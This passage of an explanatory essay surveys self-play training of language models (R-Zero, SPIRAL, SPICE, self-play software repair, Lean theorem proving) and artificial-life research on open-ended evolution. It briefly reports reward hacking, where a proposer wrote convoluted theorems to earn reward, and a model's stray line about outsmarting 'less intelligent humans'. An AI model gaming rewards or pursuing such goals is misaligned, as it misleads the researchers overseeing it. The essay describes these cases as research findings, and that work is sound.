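*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does not use Python. Its proposer and solver start as copies of the same model and then train separately. The solver answers each maths question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct, though nothing outside the model checks whether it is right. The solver trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one. The proposer's reward is highest when half of the answers match, and is reduced for questions that resemble others in the same batch.

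In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a language model played tic-tac-toe, a very small form of poker and a negotiation game against itself, writing out its reasoning before each move. The game rules decided who won, and the improving opponent took the place of a proposer. The researchers then tested the model on maths and science questions, which it had never practised. When the model trained against a fixed opponent instead, its win rate against one of Google's Gemini models rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play.

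In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in it, and the solver has to answer without seeing the document. The paper used 20,000 documents and shows how the questions changed during training. Given a passage about the solar system, the proposer asked early in training for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. Later, it used the same passage to ask how far away a star must be for a moon to cover it exactly in an eclipse.

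The fourth evaluator is a suite of software tests. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, one model both creates and repairs bugs in real software projects. As proposer, it inserts a bug and removes or weakens the tests that would catch it. As solver, it sees what those tests required and has to repair the code. Automatic checks confirm that the bug makes working tests fail and that every file changed to create the bug contributes to the failure. The system restores the original test files before judging a repair, so the solver can't pass by editing them. A failed repair can become a new, more complicated bug.

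| System | Evaluator | Starting model | Benchmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 3 coding and 6 maths tests, including HumanEval+ and AIME | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| R-Zero | Majority of the solver's answers | Qwen3-4B-Base | 7 maths tests, including MATH-500 and AIME | 42.6 → 49.9 |
| SPIRAL | Game rules | Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 maths and general tests, including MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro | 34.0 → 44.5 |
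| SPICE | Answers taken from documents | Qwen3-4B-Base | 11 maths and general tests, including GSM8K and MMLU-Pro | 35.8 → 44.9 |
| Self-play for software repair | Software tests | CWM-sft | SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro | +10.4 and +7.8 points |

The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and "4B" means about four billion weights. CWM-sft is a coding model from Meta.

Ranking the systems by these gains would be a mistake because the tests and scoring methods differ. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Huang and colleagues scored the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base at 87.8, while Liu, Jin and colleagues scored the same model at 72.6. After training, R-Zero reached 92.1 and SPICE 92.7. SPICE's gain is nearly five times as large, almost entirely because its starting score was lower.

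Liu, Jin and colleagues also ran three of the systems under the same conditions, which allows a better comparison. The starting score was 35.8. R-Zero raised it to 39.5, Absolute Zero to 40.7 and SPICE to 44.9. SPICE is their own method, but they used the published code for the other two.

The systems with a proposer also disagree about how hard a problem should be. Their formulas give these rewards, before any penalties for repetition:

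| Solver's success rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Cannot occur | 0.04 | −0.8 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.8 |

In R-Zero, "success" only means matching the most common answer, so at least one attempt always succeeds. When Liu, Jin and colleagues tried different reward formulas inside SPICE, their own led to a final score of 44.9, compared with 43.6 for R-Zero's and 40.7 for Absolute Zero's. At least in that system, the solver learned more from problems it got right about half the time than from the hardest ones it could sometimes solve.

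### What happens over many rounds

R-Zero improves for a few rounds and then gets worse. In one test, the 4B model's maths score was 48.1 after the first round, then 48.4, 49.1 and 46.5 after the next three. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after the first round. *R-Diverse* (2026) followed R-Zero for longer and found that the 4B model's score fell to 42.9 by the fifth round, about what Huang and colleagues had measured before any training. *J-Zero* (2026) puts R-Zero's peak at the second round rather than the third.

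Wrong training answers may explain part of the decline, but they can't explain all of it. As the questions got harder, the majority answer was right less often. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check samples of the training questions, and the share with correct answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. But in a separate check using Gemini, 71% of the smallest model's training answers were still correct when its performance began to decline, while the 4B model kept improving until its share fell to 49%.

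Progress can also stop when every answer is reliably checked. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the proposer learned to write long, convoluted theorems. Eventually more than 80% of them had conclusions made of several statements joined by "or". These were hard enough to earn a reward but didn't help the solver prove the theorems people wanted it to prove. Lean couldn't prevent this reward hacking because it checks only whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem is worth proving.

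Keeping the proposer fixed avoids this, but the solver soon masters the kinds of problem the proposer writes. The solver can also fail if its attempts become nearly identical. It then tends to solve a given problem either every time or never, and the proposer gets no reward in either case.

### When a model checks itself

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. It takes a few seconds to confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but much longer to find those two factors from 8,633. The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. A model can learn from its own work as long as this gap exists.

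Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers right, and its check accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones. This means 66% of the accepted answers are right, so they are better training material than the model's usual work. If the check accepted right and wrong answers equally often, only 30% of the accepted answers would be right, and the check would not improve the training material.

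R-Zero's majority vote is more accurate than a single answer when the solver's mistakes are scattered. If 40% of the solver's answers are right and the rest are all different, the vote finds the right one. But if the solver makes the same mistake half the time, the vote marks that mistake as correct and training makes it more common. *Co-rewarding* calls this a "self-consistent illusion" and tries to avoid it by adding a second source of judgment, such as the model's answers to a reworded question. Using one model as both proposer and solver seems to make the problem worse. When Huang and colleagues did this, only 63% of the first round's answers were correct, compared with 71% for separate models, and performance declined from the second round on.

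When models learn from earlier models' answers, those answers can gradually lose variety even if they are correct. Suppose a model uses a certain method in one out of every 1,000 solutions, and its successor learns only from 1,000 of the first model's solutions. The chance that none of them contains the method is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%. In that case, the successor has no example of the method to learn from, and neither does any later version. Small animal populations lose rare genes in the same way. This kind of loss, repeated over many generations of training, is part of what researchers call model collapse. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), a review of research on the subject, describes cases where a model's first answers became more accurate while its output grew less varied and it did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Huang and colleagues suspect that something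 similar contributes to R-Zero's decline, though they haven't shown it directly.

### Ways to keep the loop going

Liu, Jin and colleagues argue that a closed loop is bound to stall, because the proposer and solver know the same things and their errors build up. In their tests, SPICE scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without. Other systems also bring in outside material. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search engine, and *VisPlay* (2026) has a model ask questions about images. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives R-Zero's proposer a few problems written by people.

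Fresh human data also helps after self-play. Huang and colleagues found that a 4B model scored 2.35 points higher when it went through R-Zero before training on human-labelled problems than when it trained on those problems alone.

Running code or checking a proof prevents a wrong answer from counting as correct just because the solver agrees with itself. In the software-repair experiments, self-play throughout the run outperformed training on human-provided bug descriptions and tests. But checks like these don't guarantee stable training. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) mentions a coding model whose success rate rose and then collapsed within a single run, even though its reward came from a reliable test.

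Filtering the problems may matter more than getting the reward formula right. *Survive or Collapse* reports that a strict filter on what entered training kept self-play stable with every reward tested, even one based only on how well the solver's own answers agreed, and that no reward kept it stable without the filter. Giving the proposer access to correct answers sped up collapse when the solver was still judged by agreement. The proposer then concentrated on clean problems, where the solver's answers came to agree more quickly for reasons other than being correct.

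Several newer systems have kept improving for longer. R-Diverse, which tries to keep the problems truly varied, was still improving after five rounds, when its model with four billion weights scored 52.6 in maths. J-Zero trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver, partly on answers better than the solver can produce in a single attempt. It improved through all ten rounds, gaining 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.2 on tasks without them. Larger models may also improve for longer. In *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, a model with three billion weights was still improving after five rounds, while smaller ones levelled off sooner.

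The longest of these runs, by Bailey and colleagues, started with 3,323 theorems and lasted 200 rounds. For each theorem that the solver hadn't proved, the proposer wrote a related but easier one. A third copy of the model, the guide, scored how relevant and clearly stated the new theorem was. The system multiplied this score by the reward for difficulty, so a convoluted theorem received little reward even if it was exactly hard enough. The guide stayed fixed during training, so it couldn't drift along with the proposer.

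The solver, with seven billion weights, eventually proved more of the 3,323 theorems than a related model with 671 billion. The comparison is uneven, because the large model had four attempts at each theorem, while the solver trained on the same theorems and had eight attempts in every round. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is more informative. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to estimate how many theorems that method would prove if it ran indefinitely, and self-play with the guide proved more than that in fewer than 80 rounds. The fitted curve for self-play also levels off, at a limit 7% higher.

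### New abilities or sharper old ones

Some researchers think such training mostly sharpens abilities that a model already has. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 20% of its attempts. If it tries 16 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8<sup>16</sup>, or about 97%. Training might raise its success rate on a single attempt to 90%, which is useful, but the model could already solve the problem. If the model never solves a problem, training has no successful attempt to reinforce.

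The sharpening account fits several of the results well. Tic-tac-toe contains hardly any mathematics, so a model that gets better at maths by playing it could probably already do much of that maths. SPIRAL added 10.5 points to Qwen3-4B-Base but only 1.4 to a model that already had extensive training in reasoning. Absolute Zero raised the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B from 39.8 to 46.8, almost the same as the 46.7 that Alibaba's instruction-trained version scored on the same tests.

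The theorem-proving results are harder to explain this way. Self-play with the guide proved more theorems than sampling many proofs from the starting model, and more than reinforcement learning on the original theorems. Practising on easier theorems seems to have helped the solver occasionally prove harder ones, and training could then reinforce those successes. AlphaZero had already shown that self-play can build skill from random play, so the method is not limited to refining existing abilities. Current language systems probably do a lot to sharpen the abilities they start with and something to extend them, but extending them depends on good intermediate problems and a reliable way to check solutions.

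### What people still fix

The "zero" in these systems' names means that people supplied no new training problems, but the starting models had already learned from enormous amounts of human writing. People also chose Python and the three kinds of problem for Absolute Zero, and the games for SPIRAL. They instructed R-Zero's proposer to write competition maths problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. Bailey and colleagues chose the theorems, then read the proposer's output during a long trial run and adjusted the guide's instructions whenever they found a new kind of bad problem. People also decide when to stop training, which is important for systems like R-Zero that get worse if they run too long.

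Oversight also remains necessary because Python checks only the answer. A version of Absolute Zero built on Meta's Llama model once wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One strange passage is weak evidence that the model had that goal, but Python would not have flagged it.

These systems go further than AlphaZero in one respect, because the part that supplies the practice also learns. So far that has made a modest difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only as a solver, it scored 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained it as both solver and proposer. The systems don't change the formula that defines a good problem or the procedure that updates the weights, both of which people wrote.

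## Open-ended evolution in nature and in simulation

Most language models that write their own problems stop improving after a few rounds, and even the longest run seems to be approaching a limit. Artificial life researchers, who build evolving populations in computers, have spent decades trying to write a program as open-ended as evolution on Earth, meaning one that never stops producing new kinds of things.

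It is hard to tell whether a program has achieved open-ended evolution. Novelty alone is not enough, since a random-number generator also keeps producing new sequences.

### Counting adaptations that last

In the early 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed counting innovations that persist, on the grounds that a useful innovation tends to stay in the population. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, turned this into a test. They first choose what to count, such as genotypes (complete sets of genes) or families of species. Each of these components gets a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which it exists. Three statistics follow:

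- *Diversity* is the number of components present.
- *Mean activity* is the sum of all the counters divided by the diversity.
- *New activity* is the sum of only those counters that have just reached the age at which survival suggests usefulness, again divided by the diversity.

If three genotypes have existed for 2, 5 and 11 steps, the diversity is 3 and the mean activity is 18 / 3 = 6. If survival starts to count at about 5 steps, only the second genotype contributes to new activity, so new activity is 5 / 3 ≈ 1.7.

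A genotype can also survive by luck. To account for this, Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" beside the simulation. Whenever a creature reproduces or dies in the simulation, a randomly chosen creature does the same in the shadow. Survival times that are more common in the simulation than in its shadow are evidence of adaptation.

They applied the test to Echo, a simulation in which creatures fight, trade and mate, and to the fossil record since the Cambrian period, and found three classes of long-term behaviour:

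| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptation | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Neutral shadows, and Echo with extreme mutation rates |
| 2. Bounded adaptation | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation rates and frequent interactions |
| 3. Unbounded adaptation | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | Fossil record |

Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system of the time belonged in the third class. They also acknowledged a weakness in the fossil result. Recent rocks supply more fossils than old ones, so diversity appears to have risen faster than it did.

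The test was also too easy to pass. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built toy models that met the standard for unbounded activity but were still underwhelming. A single genotype that never changes can also raise mean activity indefinitely, because its counter keeps increasing while its counterpart in the shadow model soon dies out.

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox*, therefore replaced the single test with four measures. They first discard genotypes that have no living descendants after a set number of generations, and ignore parts of the genome that make no difference to fitness. From what remains, they calculate:

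- *Change*: how much the set of genotypes differs from the set at the previous checkpoint.
- *Novelty*: how many genotypes have never appeared at any checkpoint before.
- *Complexity*: the largest number of useful sites in any one genome.
- *Ecology*: how varied the population is, measured by Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each genotype's share of the population.

Two equally common genotypes have an entropy of 1 bit, but if one of them makes up 99% of the population, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. A population that keeps returning to earlier states, like the rock-paper-scissors players, scores above zero on change but eventually zero on novelty. Dolson and colleagues treat open-endedness as a matter of degree, which seems sensible because a single pass mark worked so badly.

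### Surprises that an observer can learn from

These measures were designed for evolving populations. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition that covers any system producing a series of things, whether organisms, scientific papers or Go programs. It depends on an observer who tries to predict what comes next. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

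*Novelty*: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T′* > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

*Learnability*: for every *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

In words, an observer who stops learning at any point will always find something harder to predict further ahead, and an observer who has seen more of the series predicts any given later item better. These invented errors fit both conditions:

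| Items seen | Error for item 4 | Error for item 5 | Error for item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Novelty means that the errors rise along each row, and learnability means that they fall down each column. A television showing random static lacks novelty, because once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, there is nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it lacks learnability, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

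Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human experts because the successive versions of the program produced during training are both novel and learnable. Later versions win with moves that professionals would hardly ever play, and professionals who study those moves play better against the program. Further training then produces versions that beat even the people who have studied the earlier ones.

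Other observers would disagree. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that already knows perfect play and tracks only how each version of the program does against it. No version would be novel to the oracle. For an average amateur, the program's play eventually becomes too strange to learn from, so it fails on learnability. The task is the same for all three observers. A system with a fixed task can count as open-ended to an observer who knows less than the system will discover but enough to follow the discoveries.

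Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time limit. AlphaGo is presumably one of these, since Go has perfect play as an end point. A system can also meet the definition without having explored its task thoroughly, as the ring attack on KataGo demonstrated. So the definition describes well when someone can keep learning from a process, but it does not distinguish a process that creates new kinds of thing from one that still has a long way to go on an old task.

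### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The best evidence on whether evolution runs out of improvements in an unchanging environment comes from an experiment on twelve *E. coli* populations that the biologist Richard Lenski started in 1988. This is the same experiment in which six of the populations evolved high mutation rates. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a fresh flask with a little glucose (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015, *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*). The population grows back 100-fold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations, and uses up the glucose. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample that they can revive later. *Simulating the host niche* reports that the experiment has now passed 80,000 generations.

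The frozen samples let the researchers compete bacteria against their own ancestors. They mix two strains that form colonies of different colours, let them grow together, and divide one strain's growth rate by the other's to get its relative fitness, *w*. About ten years into the experiment, a biologist might still have expected fitness to peak within a few thousand generations, as the review *Microbial Experimental Evolution* notes. Gains did slow down, but it was unclear whether they were approaching a limit. Two formulas fitted the first 50,000 generations fairly well, where *t* is the number of generations:

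Hyperbola: *w* = 1 + 0.7007 *t* / (*t* + 4,431)

Power law: *w* = (0.00515 *t* + 1)<sup>0.0950</sup>

The hyperbola can never exceed 1.7007. The power law has no upper limit, although each doubling of the time eventually adds only about 7% to fitness. Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations to see which formula did better:

| Generations | Gain from hyperbola | Gain from power law | Measured gain |
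|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000–60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000–60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The second row is the fairest test, because neither formula had been fitted to those generations. The power law's prediction was much closer, and if anything too low. If the power law continued to hold, relative fitness would reach about 2.25 after a million generations, which would take roughly 400 years. A simple model explains why the gains slow without assuming a ceiling. In the model, a helpful mutation adds less to bacteria that are already well adapted, and lineages with different helpful mutations compete with one another.

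Bacteria with higher relative fitness outcompete others in a shared flask, but they don't necessarily grow better alone. *The stagnation paradox* points out that evolved populations grown separately yield fewer cells than their ancestor. The bacteria have become better at beating one another, much as a Go program does in self-play.

After 15 years, cells in one of the twelve populations also evolved the ability to use citrate. The flasks contain plenty of it, but the ancestor could not use it as food under these conditions. *E. coli* has a gene for taking up citrate, but it is normally inactive when oxygen is present. In this lineage, a copying error had put a second copy of the gene next to a stretch of DNA that switches it on in oxygen. Descendants of the citrate-using cells took over the flask and diversified. After 30 years, none of the other populations had evolved this ability, according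 to Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*.

Biologists disagree about how remarkable this was. Minnich and Hovde argue in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that Lenski's starting strain lacked a working copy of a key gene, and that with another common strain, the bacteria in all twelve flasks would probably have quickly evolved the ability to use citrate. If they are right, the long wait had more to do with the starting strain than with the difficulty of innovation. The new food source still led to new kinds of bacteria in that flask, which growing slightly faster on glucose would not have done.

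### New levels of individual

After more than 80,000 generations, the flasks still contain only bacteria. The history of life also includes rarer events in which individuals that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger individual that reproduces as a whole. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called these events and a few changes in how organisms pass on information the major transitions in evolution.

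Mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in animal and plant cells, descend from free-living bacteria that came to live inside another cell. They can no longer survive outside it. Later, single cells formed lasting groups and evolved into animals and plants. A skin cell divides but leaves no descendants in the next generation of people, and its genes reach that generation only through the body's eggs or sperm. Some insects in turn formed colonies in which most members never reproduce.

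After such a transition, Lewontin's three conditions apply at a new level. Bodies differ, some leave more offspring than others, and the differences are heritable. Selection among the cells continues, and cancer is one result, but selection among bodies favours those that keep it under control. The transition also creates new traits that can vary, such as the quality of an eye or the number of legs, which no single cell has.

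This is a problem for the activity statistics, because researchers have to choose the components before they start counting. Bedau and colleagues recognised this but thought that a transition would usually also be detectable at lower levels. The origin of multicellular life, for instance, should appear as a burst of new cell types. Dolson and colleagues hoped to add a measure of major transitions to their toolbox, but did not yet have one.

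### Tierra and Avida

Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote Tierra, in which the organisms are short computer programs sharing one memory. Ray wrote the first program, which copied itself, and made the copying slightly unreliable. The programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray set no other goal. Some descendants became parasites. They had lost the instructions for copying and ran a neighbour's instead, which made them shorter and quicker to reproduce. Other programs then evolved resistance. Tierra produced a small ecology that Ray had not designed, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes its dynamics as limited.

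Avida, a later system, gives each program its own memory and a place on a grid. Each new copy of a program overwrites whatever occupied its place, so programs that copy themselves quickly have an advantage. Experimenters can also give a program more processor time as a reward for solving logic problems.

In 2003 Lenski, Charles Ofria and two colleagues used these rewards to study how evolution builds a complex feature. The hardest function they rewarded, EQU (for "equals"), compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they match. The only logic operation built into the programs was NAND, which gives 0 if both bits are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five NANDs in the right arrangement. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded eight simpler functions, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU.

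The simpler functions worked as stepping stones, because evolution could reuse their code. Natural selection can build complex functions in a computer without anyone planning the steps, as long as enough of the intermediate stages increase fitness. But people had chosen the nine functions that were rewarded, so a population that performs them all gains nothing by evolving more logic functions.

### Replicators from random code

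Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written program that copies itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with random code instead and set no score to maximise. Their "soup" held 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a programming language with ten instructions. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could overwrite any part of itself, and cut it in two again.

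In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Only 3 of another 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 rounds, so self-copying programs were rarely there from the start. Takeovers were about as common when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues turned off random mutation, and they concluded that self-copying programs arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and each other.

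Some of the same researchers have since revised that conclusion. In the original work they could detect a replicator only once it had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that finds replicators before they spread, by running a program with random partners several times in succession and checking whether most of its bytes survive. They then compared different ways of finding the first one:

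| Method | Programs tested before the first replicator, on average |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| New random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially useful number added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The last two methods had some human help, because the researchers knew which bytes a replicator needs. But the comparison removes the main reason to think that interaction is an especially good way to search. The takeover still requires interaction, because a program needs other programs to copy itself onto.

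Whether replicators emerge depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a replicator can be as short as one byte, replicators took over within 1,000 rounds in almost every run. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, none appeared after billions of program runs, although a hand-written one could spread. The shortest replicator the researchers managed to write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, and in a modified version of the language it was still 25.

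### Language models in an arms race

All of these programs vary by random copying errors or by blindly overwriting each other. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the changes. The Red Queen is a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name for the idea that species must keep evolving just to keep up with their rivals.

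The setting is Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors compete to crash each other in a shared circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells. A warrior can copy itself, scan for opponents or scatter instructions that stop any program that runs them. The fitness score rewards surviving and eliminating others. In a battle between two warriors, 2 points are spread evenly over the battle and shared by the warriors still running. If one crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5.

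Each round evolves one new warrior to beat all the earlier champions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly rewrites existing warriors, and the system tests the new versions in the game. It archives the best warrior for each style of play, defined by how much memory the warrior covers and how many processes it starts. This lets a poor warrior with an unusual style survive and possibly lead to a better one. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the single best warrior, the search did worse.

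Warriors became more versatile when their opponents changed. When Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones, the resulting collection could beat or draw with 96% of them, but the average warrior in it could do so with only 28%. Over several rounds against a growing list of champions, warriors became better at handling human-written opponents they had never met, and one beat 80% of them. Playing against up to ten past champions also produced 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles than playing against only the latest one.

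But the warriors' behaviour changed less and less from round to round, and 96 separate runs drifted towards similar behaviour though their code stayed different. Kumar and colleagues compare this with the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. The trend was weak, and on their fitted curve full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Part of the slowing comes from the method itself, because the newest champion is one of two opponents in the second round but only one of ten in the tenth, so each round changes the challenge less. The old champions also never adapt, whereas rivals in nature do.

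### Why runs level off

Dolson and colleagues reported that researchers in the field agreed nobody was close to building a fully open-ended system. The newer simulations have not obviously changed that. In one of the random-code experiments, replicators kept changing after they took over but stayed broadly similar, and some very short ones hardly changed. Researchers have offered several explanations for this.

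The simplest explanation is that the simulated worlds are too small. Dolson and colleagues ran Avida with 500 to 2,000 organisms, while a single flask in Lenski's experiment holds hundreds of millions of bacteria, each with a genome of more than four million letters. A small world also offers few different ways to survive. POET is a system that evolves obstacle courses along with the agents that cross them. Hughes and colleagues expect it to stop once its agents can handle every terrain it can generate. A larger world would delay that, but not necessarily prevent it.

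Size can't be the whole explanation, since Lenski's flasks are a very simple environment and the bacteria are still adapting. The physics may matter more, meaning the basic rules that determine what organisms can be made of and do. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the random-code soup runs on a fixed interpreter, the software that carries out the instructions. Evolution can rearrange those instructions but can't add new kinds. Fixed rules alone can't be what stops evolution in a simulation, though, because the laws of chemistry are fixed too. Chemistry allows an enormous variety of molecules, and small changes can produce many of the useful ones. SUBLEQ can in principle express any computation but still produced no replicators, which shows that a simulation may not reach everything its rules allow.

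A related idea is that organisms have to create opportunities for other organisms, as trees do for birds and beetles. Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed this as one of several necessary conditions for open-ended evolution. Soros later tested it in Chromaria, a world where coloured creatures have to find a place matching their colours before they can reproduce. They then become part of the environment for later creatures. Dolson and colleagues report that Soros removed the proposed conditions in different control experiments and found that change and novelty depended on them. This is good evidence about Chromaria, but nobody knows how far it applies elsewhere.

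Other researchers point to the lack of major transitions. In most of these simulations the programmer decides what an individual is, whether a 64-byte program or a warrior, and two individuals cannot become one that reproduces as a unit. This would explain why simulations produce better replicators but not new kinds of individual. It doesn't explain why they level off so early, since life on Earth probably spent well over a billion years as single cells without mitochondria and still evolved a great deal.

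Finally, some of the levelling off may be a measurement error. Researchers have often judged by eye whether a curve is bounded, and a curve that rises without limit at a falling rate looks much like one with a ceiling. When researchers fitted both formulas to only the first part of the *E. coli* data, the hyperbola consistently underestimated later gains. Formal definitions can also misclassify such curves. Bedau and colleagues call a quantity unbounded only if it keeps growing at least in proportion to time, so anything that followed the bacteria's power law would count as bounded, despite having no limit.

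Better statistics would probably move some systems out of the "levelled off" category, but the programs would be no more varied. Reading the code shows that late replicators do much the same thing as early ones.

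## Systems that generate their own environments

In most artificial-life simulations, the organisms evolve while their environment stays much the same. Reinforcement learning often has a similar limitation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that an agent in a fixed environment stops learning when it meets no new challenges. Some researchers have therefore built systems that keep changing the environment while the agents learn. This work grew out of an earlier discovery that rewarding progress towards a goal can make the goal harder to reach.

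### Rewarding difference

Suppose evolution is used to produce a program that steers a simulated robot to the exit of a maze, and the robots selected are those that finish the shortest straight-line distance from the exit. If a dead end runs right up to the exit, robots that drive into it outscore robots on the correct route, which may lead away from the exit at first. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such problems deceptive and compare them to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when people pull and loosens only when they push their fingers together.

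Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and selects robots whose behaviour is unusual. In the maze, behaviour means where the robot finishes. A robot's novelty is the average distance from its finishing point to the *k* nearest finishing points of other robots, including an archive of earlier ones. With *k* = 2, a robot whose nearest neighbours finished 1 and 3 metres away scores 2, while one that finished in a crowded dead end, with neighbours 0.1 and 0.3 metres away, scores 0.2. Once enough robots have visited the dead end, selection favours those that go somewhere else.

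Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes a maze test with 40 runs of each method, in which selecting for closeness to the exit produced a successful robot in 3 runs and novelty search did so in 39. The maze's outer walls probably helped novelty search by limiting the places a robot could reach, which included the exit. On an open plain, robots could keep finding new places to stop without coming near a target. Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search also leads to more complex behaviour, since simple behaviours soon run out. But behaviour can keep getting more complex only while the environment has room for it, and a maze doesn't have much.

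Stanley had begun to doubt explicit goals because of Picbreeder, a website he built with his students. It showed visitors 15 variations of an image, and when they clicked on the most interesting one, it produced 15 variations of that. In 2007 Stanley was breeding an alien face when its eyes drifted down and began to look like wheels, and he ended up with a sports car. When he traced the ancestry of other striking images, nearly all of them had come from something that looked completely different. In Avida, researchers could list the simpler functions that might lead to EQU, but nobody would have listed an alien face as a step towards a car. Tracing successes backwards shows only that such detours happen, and the maze is better evidence that they help, because both methods attempted the same problem.

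MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, looks for solutions that are both good and different from one another. People choose a few features of behaviour and divide their values into a grid. The program repeatedly picks a stored solution, changes it slightly and tests the result, which it keeps if the matching cell of the grid is empty or holds a worse solution. For example, a change to a slow, stable walker may produce a poor fast one, which survives if the "fast" cell is empty and may later lead to something better. The archive of Core War programs worked this way. A related archive of gaits helped a six-legged robot walk again soon after it lost the use of a leg.

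In both methods, people decide what counts as different by choosing the distance measure or the grid. The maze or the robot's task also stays the same throughout.

### POET: obstacle courses and walkers

POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, changes the problems as well as the solutions. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested it with simulated two-legged walkers on two-dimensional courses of stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. Each course has its own walker, controlled by a small neural network. POET starts with flat ground and a walker whose weights are random, then repeats four steps, the second and third of which go together:

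1. *Train the walkers.* POET tests 512 slightly altered copies of each walker's weights on its course and shifts the weights towards the copies that did better.
2. *Change the courses.* When a walker scores at least 200, POET can copy its course with small random changes, such as slightly higher stumps or wider gaps.
3. *Filter the new courses.* POET keeps a new course only if the walker it starts with scores between 50 and 300 there, so that the course is neither too hard nor too easy. Courses that differ most from earlier ones get priority.
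4. *Try transfers.* POET tests walkers from other courses on each course. If one does better than the current walker, either immediately or after one training step, a copy takes over.

A walker gains points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. Wang and colleagues counted a course as solved if the walker reached the end with at least 230 points. POET kept up to 20 courses active and removed the oldest to make room for new ones.

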